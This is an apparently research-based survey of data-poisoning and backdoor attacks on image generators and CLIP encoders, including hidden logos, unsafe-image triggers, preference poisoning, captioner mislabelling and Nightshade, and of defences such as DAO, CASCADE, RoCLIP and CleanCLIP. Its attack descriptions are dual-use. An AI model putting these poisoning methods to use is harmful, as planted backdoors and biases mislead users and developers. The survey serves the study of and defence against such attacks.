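A logo hidden in a picture can become visible when the picture is edited. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hid logos in plain backgrounds by changing colour values by only 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. When a user later asked an image editor to add a related object, the editor sometimes drew the logo clearly. With a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, this happened in 45% of requests to add a car but only 4% of requests to add a bag.

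In one version of the attack, the attacker distributes a tampered generator instead of poisoned data. The generator adds the hidden logo by itself, and the logo appeared in an average of 32% of the edited pictures. Sun and colleagues trained this behaviour into LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. People also share such adapters separately as plug-ins for existing generators, so a tampered adapter could spread that way too, and checking the original generator would not reveal it.

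### Unsafe pictures from ordinary prompts

The same methods can plant content that is much worse than advertising. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 so that an ordinary prompt for a cat or dog produced pictures resembling a hateful meme. Twenty poisoned pictures were enough for each of the four memes they tried, and sometimes five were. They measured the resemblance with an image encoder and did not use human viewers.

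In this study, the attacker controls the training and passes on the finished model. The poisoned pictures were the whole training set, and the model went through them 40 times. These low counts therefore do not mean that five pictures on the web could corrupt a generator.

The basic attack is hard to hide because it also affects prompts it didn't target. After the researchers poisoned "cat", prompts for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks also produced pictures resembling the meme. In one case with 20 poisoned pictures, the model's FID rose from 40 to 92, meaning its pictures in general became much less like real ones.

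Nightshade's bleed-through follows distances between text embeddings. Wu and colleagues instead measured the similarity of two prompts, p and q, from the pictures that a clean model draws for them:

$$S(p,q)=\frac{1}{|I_p|\,|I_q|}\sum_{i\in I_p}\sum_{j\in I_q}\cos\big(E(i),E(j)\big)$$

I_p and I_q are sets of 100 pictures each, and E is an image encoder. The formula compares every picture in I_p with every picture in I_q and averages the results. Even prompts for cats and trucks, which seem unrelated to a person, had a similarity of 0.60. The more similar a prompt was to the poisoned one, the more its pictures resembled the meme.

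Four subjects are too few to establish a general rule, but another experiment supports the role of similarity. Adding correctly captioned pictures of a closely related subject to the training data reduced the spread, even to some less similar subjects. Adding pictures of an unrelated subject did not protect the closely related one. Still, part of the spread may come from the extreme training set, because if every training picture resembles the meme, nothing in the training data helps preserve how the model draws trucks.

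### Implanting a bias

An attacker can also poison training data to plant a bias that no single picture would reveal, such as a tendency to draw nearly every chief executive as bald. Naseh and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack, called B², which is triggered by a combination of several words.

*The Alignment Illusion* compares B² with BadReward, an attack on a later stage of training. At that stage, people choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, and trainers use these choices to improve the generator. The study found that training on unpoisoned choices gradually weakened a bias planted earlier, which gives an attacker a reason to poison the choices instead.

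Some trainers first use the choices to train a reward model r, which gives a picture x a score for a prompt p. If people preferred picture x_w to picture x_l, the loss is:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x_w)-r(p,x_l)\big)$$

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If both pictures have the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred picture scores 2 points more, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore raises the scores of features that preferred pictures share. The generator then learns to draw pictures with high scores. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on the choices.

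### Poisoning honest choices

BadReward works even when annotators are honest. To link "CEO" with baldness, the attacker submits two pictures of executives with hair, one good and one noticeably worse. Faint changes to the good picture, at most 8 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, make the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a bald executive. Annotators choose that picture because it looks better, but the reward model learns to favour baldness when the prompt mentions a CEO. In a small test with 120 pairs, annotators preferred the altered picture 92% of the time.

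The attacker has to get picture pairs into the annotation process and know which image encoder the trainer uses. In the main tests, 2% of the choices were poisoned, which implies about 900, given that the clean dataset had 44,900. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the attacker's concept, as judged by a majority of three vision-language models. The last column is for training with a reward model.

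| Prompt about | Attacker's concept | Clean | B² | BadReward, DPO | BadReward, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a traffic accident | blood | 5% | 86% | 41% | 93% |
| an attractive lady | black skin | 2% | 92% | 88% | 68% |
| a CEO | baldness | 9% | 77% | 92% | 65% |
| fruit | strawberries | 6% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| a cat | anime style | 0% | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| an old person | eyeglasses | 8% | 72% | 92% | 88% |

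The study attributes much of the attack's strength with a reward model to repetition. The generator draws new pictures, the poisoned reward model scores them, and each round strengthens the bias. But the attack doesn't need this loop. DPO works without it and gave a higher rate than the reward-model method for five of the six concepts. On Stable Diffusion XL, each method gave the higher rate for three concepts.

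BadReward may have failed with anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because the clean model drew none in 256 attempts, and a reward model can only reinforce what the generator already draws at least occasionally. Stable Diffusion XL drew anime cats 4% of the time before the attack, and BadReward raised this to 53% with a reward model and 83% with DPO. DPO can train the generator on concepts it has not yet drawn, but its low rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 suggests that it also works poorly for a style the generator can barely produce.

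## Does poisoning work on the way generators are trained now?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained generators on captions that the attacker had written or chosen. Developers now mostly replace web captions with ones written by a vision-language model. Researchers have also built tools that find and remove the faint changes that poison such as Nightshade depends on.

### Captions written by a model

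In their 2025 study of poisoned captions, Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. The developers of three, including Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, have not documented their training data or captions. Nine of the other ten used images from the internet. OpenAI reported in 2023 that captions from a vision-language model had significantly improved DALL-E 3, and every documented generator in the survey since then has used such captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, but the other developers used public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

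Developers made this change to improve quality, but it also corrects the simplest kind of poison, an image with the wrong caption. If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, the captioner replaces the caption with a description of the cat, and the generator trains on a correct pair. Recaptioning would probably also weaken attacks that depend on exact wording, such as the one that makes a logo appear for "4K, high quality" or SilentBadDiffusion, which uses repeated phrases.

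Nightshade is harder to counter this way, because its altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog. Shan and colleagues replaced the captions of their poisoned images with new ones from BLIP, an early captioning model, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. The new captions still mentioned the poisoned concept, and the generator still trained on the hidden features of the destination concept.

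In tests, a filter that removes pictures that do not match their captions caught 89% of ordinary mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's images. To get 100 images past such a filter, an attacker would need to supply about 190.

The BLIP result may overstate how well Nightshade works today. BLIP writes short captions, while newer captioners can write several detailed sentences, which would spread Nightshade's effect over many words. A new caption may also leave out the word the artist meant to poison. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists to choose one precise tag for each picture, such as "supergirl" instead of "girl", and to put it in the alt text or near the image. If a captioner writes "a woman in a red cape" instead, the poison acts mainly on "woman", which has far more clean pictures to outweigh it.

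### Making the captioner write the wrong caption

Wu and colleagues found a way for attackers to exploit recaptioning, which they call adversarial mislabelling. To make a generator draw cats for "dog", the attacker slightly alters a photograph of a cat so that the trainer's own captioning software captions it as a dog, creating the mismatched pair.

| Poison meant to turn "dog" into cats | What a person sees | Caption after recaptioning | What the generator learns for "dog" |
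|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mismatched pair | a cat | cat | nothing false |
| Nightshade | a dog | dog | hidden cat features |
| Adversarial mislabelling | a cat | dog | real pictures of cats |

For a cat photograph x and a dog photograph x_d, the attacker searches for a small change δ:

$$\min_{\delta}\;D\big(\varphi(x+\delta),\,\varphi(x_d)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

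Here φ is the captioner's image encoder and D is the distance between two sets of features. The limit ε allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, twice the limit in many of the attacks described earlier.

The researchers counted a picture as mislabelled only if its caption named the poisoned concept, did not name the real subject, and matched the dog photograph better than the cat photograph according to CLIP. They tested three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. The attack succeeded on 71% to 73% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89% to 93% of those from a collection of more detailed photographs. The researchers suggest that the plain backgrounds common in LAION-Aesthetics leave less room to hide the changes. Asking CogVLM for its caption in different words, or in more detail, made little difference.

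They then fine-tuned three generators on the mislabelled pictures. Prompts for a poisoned concept failed 95% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% with Stable Diffusion XL and 99% with FLUX. But as in their test of ordinary mismatched pairs, poison made up a quarter of the training samples (3,125 of 12,500), far more than an attacker could expect to supply. The researchers also used only pictures that had already fooled the captioner. This gave them only a small advantage, because at a mislabelling rate of 91%, an attacker would need about 137 pictures per concept to get 125 wrong captions.

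Smaller amounts of poison also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisoned images per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that failed | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

If the number of attacked concepts and the size of the dataset stayed the same, 25 images per concept would add up to 5% of the data. The share was smaller, about 2.5%, when the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch, but that attack used 500 images per concept.

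### Captioners the attacker cannot download

Those attackers had a copy of the captioner. Without one, the basic attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues improved it by designing each image change to work against eight public image encoders at once. The attack then succeeded 73% of the time on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, but only 19% on CogVLM, probably because CogVLM's encoder differs more from those eight.

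The improved attack also fooled commercial captioning services, Google's 45% of the time and Microsoft's 42%. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the pictures that had received wrong captions. Prompts for poisoned concepts failed 73% of the time with captions from Google and 82% with captions from Microsoft. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 73% against the captioning services, but that figure refers to these failures in the fine-tuned model.

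A real attacker could select pictures the same way, since a thousand captions cost $1.50 or less, but not with a captioner that a developer keeps private. The study also does not show that any commercial generator trains on captions from these two services. The researchers told both companies, and Microsoft replied that the weakness had no security impact.

### What it costs to block mislabelling

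A trainer can compress, blur or add noise to a copy of each picture before captioning it, then train on the original picture with the new caption. Wu and colleagues tested this with the four pairs of concepts that were easiest to mislabel. They also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the poison with the trainer's defences in mind.

| Treatment before captioning | Wrong captions, basic attack | Wrong captions, adaptive attack | Failed prompts, basic attack | Failed prompts, adaptive attack |
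|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

A defence has to stop nearly all the poison. Noise reduced wrong captions to 26%, leaving about 33 of 125 poisoned pictures per concept, but the generator still failed on 58% of prompts.

The trainer can also filter the finished pairs. At a setting that discards 5% of clean pairs, filters based on image quality and caption quality removed almost none of the poison, and a filter based on the generator's training loss removed 45%. A CLIP check for captions that do not fit their pictures removed all of it. Against the adaptive attack, the same check removed only 6% of the poison. But that attacker knew exactly which defences the trainer used, which is a strong assumption when the company does not publish its methods.

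Purifying every picture with a diffusion model was more reliable and cut the adaptive attack's rate of wrong captions to 1.7%. But it also damaged clean pictures, which made their captions less accurate. The average similarity between a picture and its caption fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the data fell below the cutoff of 0.2 that trainers commonly use. A generator trained on these captions drew rocks by the sea but left out the two birds in the prompt.

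Purification was also slow. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds each. At that speed, 600 million pictures would take one card about 850 years. These results may be too pessimistic, because the purifier was an older model trained on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that a more recent purification model worked significantly better on protected artworks than an outdated one.

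Some developers run several captioners on each picture and choose one of the captions, as Nvidia did for its generator SANA. Wu and colleagues imitated this with three captioners. When the choice was highly random, the adaptive attack produced wrong captions for 38% of poisoned pictures, and 60% of prompts failed. The rates rose to 99% and 84% when the system always took the caption that best matched the picture according to CLIP, because the adaptive poison makes the false caption score well on CLIP.

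### Generators that build pictures from tokens

Adversarial mislabelling should work on many kinds of generator, because a picture of a cat captioned as a dog is wrong training data for any of them. Nightshade depends more on the generator's design, because it alters the features that a particular image compressor extracts.

Not all current generators are diffusion models. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in a paper on removing image protection with ordinary generators, describe OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator as autoregressive, although its full design is not public. An autoregressive generator turns a picture into a sequence of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. For a prompt c and a picture with n tokens, the probability of the picture is:

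$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1},c)$$

*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) presents the first backdoor attack on such generators. The attack targets unified models, which produce text and pictures in one sequence. Some poisoned pairs match a prompt containing a trigger word with a picture that includes a logo. Others match such a picture with text that praises the brand. After training, the trigger leads the model to draw the logo. The picture's tokens then become part of the input for the text that follows, so the model writes the praise as well.

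Poisoning 1% of the training samples was enough to create this chain. The version that needs only poisoned data succeeded 63.1% of the time on average with Janus-Pro. In another version, the attacker changed the weights of the model Liquid, and an ordinary word such as "cool" produced matching brand promotion or political content in 55% of outputs. Braun and colleagues also found that training the model in both directions on the same image–text pairs works as a defence, greatly weakening the link between trigger and target.

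The study shows that poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a generator that is not a diffusion model. It does not show how many poisoned images it would take to corrupt an everyday word such as "dog", because clean pictures of dogs would counteract the poison. Recaptioning might also break this attack, because a captioner would probably mention the logo and omit the trigger. None of these experiments used a generator released in 2026.

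### Removing protection from artists' pictures

Glaze, Nightshade's sister tool, also makes faint changes to pictures, but it is meant to stop people from imitating an artist's style by fine-tuning a generator on the artist's pictures.

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists. People compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, they would prefer each set of imitations half the time. When the researchers first treated the protected pictures with ordinary image-processing software, people preferred the imitations made from them more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever of the three protections had been used.

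Glaze was weak even when the researchers did not try to remove it. People preferred the imitation made from protected pictures 30% of the time, while Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The researchers attribute the gap to small differences in how they fine-tuned the generator, which an artist cannot control. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists a new attack according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* website, but an update cannot protect copies that somebody has already downloaded.

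Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, extended this work to Nightshade. Anyone can download the protection tools, so the researchers could make as many protected pictures as they needed to teach LightShed what the changes typically look like. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed takes a new picture and produces an estimate of the change, a cleaned copy and a detection score. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. A single LightShed model can also recognise pictures protected by different tools.

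At that rate, only two of every 10,000 Nightshade images would escape detection, so getting 100 into a training set would take about 500,000. The result applies to the kinds of changes LightShed has learned, and a redesigned Nightshade might escape detection until somebody made new examples for LightShed to learn from. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* page lists version 1.0.

A developer who detects a Nightshade image can discard it, which protects the generator and also suits an artist who did not want the picture used for training. Removing the poison is worse for the artist, because the developer can then train on the picture. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists remain at risk of this even when they use Nightshade.

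Removing protection from images may no longer require a specialised tool. Pleimling and colleagues removed six kinds of protection with ordinary image-to-image generators and did better than LightShed on pictures protected with Mist. Their case studies did not include Nightshade.

### A deterrent that was not meant to last

Nightshade's developers say on its website, as quoted by The American Genius, that it is "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time" but can evolve to keep up with countermeasures. They also describe Glaze as "not a permanent solution".

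Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a last defence against companies that scrape pictures despite requests not to. Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Nightshade, describe deterrence as the main goal of such tools. They planned to release a version of adversarial mislabelling for artists, called Hemlock. On this view, a tool can succeed without corrupting any generator if it makes checking and cleaning scraped pictures so expensive that developers prefer to pay for licensed ones.

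LightShed weakens that argument if developers can run something like it cheaply on millions of pictures. Its code is available only on request and only for research, so a company would probably have to build its own version. Nightshade also depends on treated pictures going undetected. Its user guide advises against labelling them "Nightshaded", because developers could then easily filter them out.

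### Has Nightshade changed a commercial generator?

People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in the five days after its release, according to Shan and colleagues. But none of the studies described here documents Nightshade changing a commercial generator.

The effect is probably small. Nightshade cannot affect pictures that companies collected before artists treated them, as Shan confirmed in an interview with Keegan (2023) for *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*. The treated pictures are also likely to be spread over many subjects. If artists posted a million of them, divided evenly among 1,000 tags, each tag would have 1,000, far fewer than the rough estimate of 20,000 needed to poison an average concept during original training on 600 million images. Poisoning a smaller update would take fewer pictures, but the right ones would have to be in its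 training data.

Outsiders would also find it hard to detect an effect. Clean generators sometimes draw the wrong subject too, up to 8% of the time in Shan and colleagues' tests, so a modest rise could look like ordinary error. A developer who noticed a serious problem before release could restore an earlier copy of the model without telling anyone. Shan told Keegan that companies say little about whether such poison worries them or whether they can get around it. To prove that Nightshade had worked, an outsider would have to show that a generator fails unusually often on a particular word and that its training data, which few developers disclose, contained enough treated pictures of that subject.

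## Can trainers detect or remove the poison?

Whoever trains an encoder on web data can search the data for poison beforehand, train in a way that resists it, or repair the finished model. The obvious check before training is to discard pairs whose image and caption do not match. This worked well in small fine-tuning tests by Yang, He and colleagues. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter against nine backdoor attacks on CLIP. But to catch every poisoned pair, the filter had to discard an average of 46% of the clean ones, because clean and poisoned pairs often have similar matching scores.

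### Poison in sparse neighbourhoods

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, look for poisoned pictures by examining each picture's neighbours in the embedding space, rather than how well it fits its caption. They first train CLIP on the untrusted data, including any poison. The trained model places pictures with the trigger close together and far from ordinary pictures. They then compare each picture with a random sample of 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, about four in five samples contain no other poisoned picture, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are nearly all clean and far away.

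The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) turns this into a number:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here q is the picture's embedding, N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and d_k is the distance from a point to its own k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. If a picture's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, and each of its 16 neighbours is 0.6 from its own 16th neighbour, the score is 1.5. A picture in a typical neighbourhood scores about 1. A refined version, DAO, estimates how many dimensions the data spreads out in around each neighbour, and raises that neighbour's ratio to that power. If the estimate is five for every neighbour, the score of 1.5 becomes 7.6.

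A lack of other poisoned pictures in the sample cannot fully explain DAO's success. When 5% of the pictures (about 115,000) were poisoned, a sample would contain roughly 100 poisoned ones, yet DAO still ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one 99.7% of the time. At 10%, this fell to 65%, but raising k to 256 restored it to nearly 100%.

The main tests used a ResNet-50 image encoder and the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that were still online. The researchers scored the pairs with DAO, discarded the highest-scoring 10%, and trained a new model on the rest.

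| Attack | Poisoned pairs (rate) | Clean pairs flagged when catching 95% of the poison | Attack success before filtering | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | about 230 (0.01%) | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch on correctly captioned pictures | about 1,600 (0.07%) | 11.5% | 95% | 0% |
| Photo filter as trigger | about 2,300 (0.1%) | 0.3% | 79% | 10% |
| Three triggers, each with its own target | about 2,300 (0.1%) | 4.3% | 75% | 15% |
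| One chosen picture, no trigger | about 230 (0.01%) | 0.06% | 100% | 0% |

Even a very accurate filter flags mostly clean data, because poison is so rare. To catch about 220 of the pairs with a patch, DAO would also flag about 6,400 clean ones. Losing those clean pairs would do the model little harm. In the patch test, discarding 10% of the data lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 17.0% to 16.2%, partly because many of the discarded images were useless, including some that were notices that a picture was no longer available.

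Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, or about one GPU-hour. At that speed, 10 billion pairs would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. Training took more compute than scoring here, with about 100 GPU-hours for the model that supplies the embeddings and then a second training run on the filtered data. The filter was less reliable with a vision transformer, so Huang and colleagues recommend filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains.

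### A backdoor that nobody planted

Among the highest-scoring images in the unpoisoned dataset, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures that shared a caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They suspected that these had accidentally created a backdoor. To test this, they searched for a pattern that would make CLIP match any picture to that caption. The pattern they found worked on 92% of ImageNet pictures in their own model and 99% in a public model from the OpenCLIP project.

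This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The search started from one of the cake pictures, so the pattern may work partly because it looks like a cake. Two comparison searches for a pattern that would suggest a great white shark produced patterns that worked on only 45% and 13% of pictures, but those searches started from random noise. Also, the OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M, while the count of 798 comes from a different, smaller collection.

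### Losing fewer clean pairs

Chen and colleagues designed a two-stage filter called CASCADE to catch the poison while discarding less of the clean data. An image-captioning model first produces a text embedding for each picture. A pair is suspicious if the picture matches this embedding much better than it matches its actual caption. CASCADE accepts the pairs with the smallest gaps between the two matches as clean and treats the 100 with the largest gaps as examples of poison.

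It then compares the captions of the remaining pairs with those 100 examples. Captions written for one attack tend to be alike because they all describe the target class. The distance α of a caption from the examples is one minus its average cosine similarity to them. CASCADE converts this distance into a conformal p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{1+100}$$

The numerator counts the examples that are at least as far from the other examples as the new caption is. If 60 are, p is 61/101, or 0.60, and the caption looks like typical poison. If only one is, p is 0.02. A trainer who accepts pairs with a p-value of at most 0.05 should wrongly accept no more than 5% of the poisoned pairs tested at this stage.

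That guarantee limits how much poison gets through but not how much clean data is lost, so the loss has to be measured. It also assumes that the 100 examples are representative of the remaining poison, which is doubtful because CASCADE picks them for being extreme. In tests on Conceptual Captions with a poison rate of 0.5%, or about 15,000 pairs in the full dataset, catching all the poison meant discarding an average of 5.8% of clean pairs with CASCADE and 7.9% with DAO. DAO did better against BadCLIP, losing 8.7% of clean pairs compared with 15.4% for CASCADE.

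Models trained on the data that CASCADE accepted had an average attack success rate of 0.1%, down from 80%. Their ImageNet accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.7% for models trained on clean data.

### Finding patches in unlabelled images

Filters that depend on captions cannot help with unlabelled images. In 2023, Tejankar and colleagues introduced PatchSearch, which searches for the trigger itself. The trainer first trains an encoder on the untrusted images and sorts their embeddings into clusters. The trainer then cuts out the part of each image that most affects the encoder, pastes it on other images, and counts how many of them move to a different cluster. A trigger should move many more images than a piece of an ordinary dog photograph would. Finally, the trainer removes the images that contain the trigger and trains again.

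This approach suits a compact patch. A pattern like CTRL's, which covers the whole image, leaves no obvious piece to cut out.

### Breaking false pairs during training

RoCLIP, a defence that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents CLIP from training on the same false pair in every pass over the data. The trainer keeps a changing pool of random captions, equal to about 2% of the dataset. In every third pass, CLIP trains on each image with the pool caption most similar to that image, instead of the image's own caption. A photograph of a deer with a false caption about a truck will probably get a caption about animals. The method also randomly alters the images and captions.

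The researchers tested RoCLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The targeted attack gave each of 16 pictures 50 false captions, for a total of 800 poisoned pairs (0.08%). RoCLIP cut the number of pictures successfully attacked from 15 (94%) to two (12.5%). It also cut the success rate of a patch backdoor with 150 poisoned pairs (0.015%) from 78% to zero. Linear probes mostly became more accurate, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%.

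Much of the protection comes from the random alterations. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs and without the caption pool, the alterations cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and that of the backdoor from 42% to 0.3%. Adding the pool brought both rates to zero but lowered a linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 67%.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, replaced RoCLIP with SafeCLIP, which tries to keep false pairs out of CLIP's loss from the start. For the first five passes, images train only with other images and captions only with other captions. The deer photograph moves towards other deer, and its false caption towards other captions about trucks. One pass with the ordinary CLIP loss then links the image and caption embeddings, at a learning rate so low that the poison has little effect.

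The pairs with clearly high similarity form a "safe" set, initially 11% of the million-pair dataset. The CLIP loss then applies only to this set, while the model continues to train separately on the images and captions of the "risky" pairs. The safe set grows by one percentage point of the data after each pass. On both one million and three million pairs, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 94% to zero and that of four kinds of backdoor to at most 0.3%. Average accuracy over ten datasets rose slightly, and training took about 30% longer. At a poison rate of 0.5%, however, the method could not separate most of the poison from the clean data.

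Independent tests by Huang and colleagues were less favourable. SafeCLIP stopped the plain patch, but attacks using a photo filter or a faint overlaid picture still succeeded more than 50% of the time. Targeted poisoning still worked under both SafeCLIP and RoCLIP. That result comes from a single picture, as does the success of their own filter against targeted poisoning.

### Repairing a finished encoder

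A trainer who discovers a backdoor after training can try to remove it with clean data. Because ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor in place, *CleanCLIP* adds a loss that trains each encoder on its own:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}-\frac{\lambda_2}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j,\tilde u_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\langle u_j,\tilde u_k\rangle/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_j,\tilde v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\langle v_j,\tilde v_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

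As before, u_j and v_j are the embeddings of an image and its caption, and the tilde marks a randomly altered copy. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The added terms train the model to match each image and each caption with its own altered copy, without linking images to captions.

The researchers planted backdoors by poisoning 1,500 of 3 million training pairs (0.05%), then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows the attack success rates, and its last row shows average accuracy on clean images.

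| Trigger | No repair | CLIP loss only | Separate training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Faint overlay | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Patch on correctly captioned pictures | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% |
| *Accuracy on clean images* | 18.9% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 18.5% |

Separate training weakens the links between images and captions in general, including the false one, so accuracy falls. The CLIP loss then maintains the links that the clean data supports. The order matters, since the patch still worked 91% of the time when the researchers used the combined loss from the start, on poisoned data.

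The repair also needs plenty of data that the trainer knows is clean. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still had a success rate of 53%. A trainer with labelled images has a stronger option, at least for a single classification task. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures reduced the success rates of all four backdoors to 0.2% or less.

A similar remedy works for encoders trained without captions. Trainers can use distillation, in which a second encoder learns to imitate the poisoned one on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the second encoder is unlikely to learn the poisoned one's response to it. The paper that introduced the patch attack on unlabelled images reports results for MoCo v2 models whose training data included about 1,300 patched images (1%). Distillation on a clean quarter of ImageNet-100 reduced the average number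 of patched test images classified as the target class from 1,683 to 38, close to the level of a clean model, but lowered accuracy from 50% to 45%. With only 5% of the dataset, the backdoor remained weak but accuracy fell to 32%.

### Inspecting an encoder without its training data

People who download an encoder usually cannot examine its training data, but they can search the model for a trigger. According to Wang and colleagues, DECREE (2023) reconstructs triggers and performs well on image encoders. Their own search of text encoders found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's CLIP. Attackers can prepare for this kind of search, as BadVision shows.

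Wang and colleagues' own detector, AMDET, looks for word triggers in text encoders. They noticed that a trigger makes the embeddings of all the tokens in a sentence unusually similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. This happens because the other tokens direct most of their attention to the trigger. AMDET inserts an adjustable embedding at the start of ordinary sentences and searches for a value that makes the token embeddings this similar. A further check is meant to distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones.

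In tests on 3,600 clean and backdoored models, AMDET had an F1 score of 90%, which combines the share of backdoored models it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A scan takes about five minutes on one graphics card. The method assumes a fixed trigger that sends every text to the same target.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a defense for users who can only submit pictures to a model. Their program covers one part of a picture at a time and measures how far the picture's embedding moves. If covering a small area has an unusually large effect, the program paints over that area before classifying the picture. In the best case, this reduced an attack's success rate to 1%.

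### Why these backdoors may be harder to separate

Many defences were first developed for supervised classifiers. Li and colleagues, who designed CTRL, argue in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that these defences transfer badly to contrastive learning because the trigger and the target class share features there. This is consistent with their earlier CTRL experiments, in which triggered images overlapped with the target class.

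Tests of older detectors on CLIP partly support the argument. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags samples that a model learns unusually quickly. An adapted version in *CleanCLIP* found 65% of 1,500 poisoned pairs that had a patch and a false caption, but only three of 1,500 when the captions were correct. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output as the whole image. In Huang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, it ranked patched pairs with false captions as more suspicious than clean pairs 97% of the time, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the captions were correct.

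DAO's success shows that poison in CLIP's training data is not inherently hard to find. But DAO also has the most trouble with poisoned pictures whose captions are correct. It ranked them as more suspicious than clean pairs 97% of the time with a ResNet-50 but only 71% with a vision transformer, although the attack rarely worked on that model. Attacks on unlabelled images usually resemble this difficult case, because the attacker adds the trigger to real pictures of the target class. Huang et al. and Chen et al. tested their filters only on CLIP, so their results may overstate how well the filters would work on SimCLR or MoCo.

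### Attackers who know the defence

Several of these defences have faced attackers who planned for them:

| Defence | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DAO and SLOF | controlled training and penalised high outlier scores | the poison was no harder to find |
| CASCADE | made triggered pictures resemble the target class and varied the captions | clean pairs lost rose from 5.8% to 11.4% |
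| RoCLIP | used similar-looking classes, such as dogs and cats | the defence still worked |
| SafeCLIP | added a patch to correctly captioned pictures | 0% attack success |
| CleanCLIP | used BadCLIP's optimised patch | 90% attack success |

The first four results come from the developers of the defences, and their tests differ in difficulty. CASCADE faced the hardest test of the four because the attacker worked against both stages. A test that penalises outlier scores during training is less informative about an attacker who can only choose the pictures and captions. BadCLIP is closer to that threat, and Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded 12% of the time after filtering with DAO, 47% with RoCLIP and 0.3% with CASCADE.

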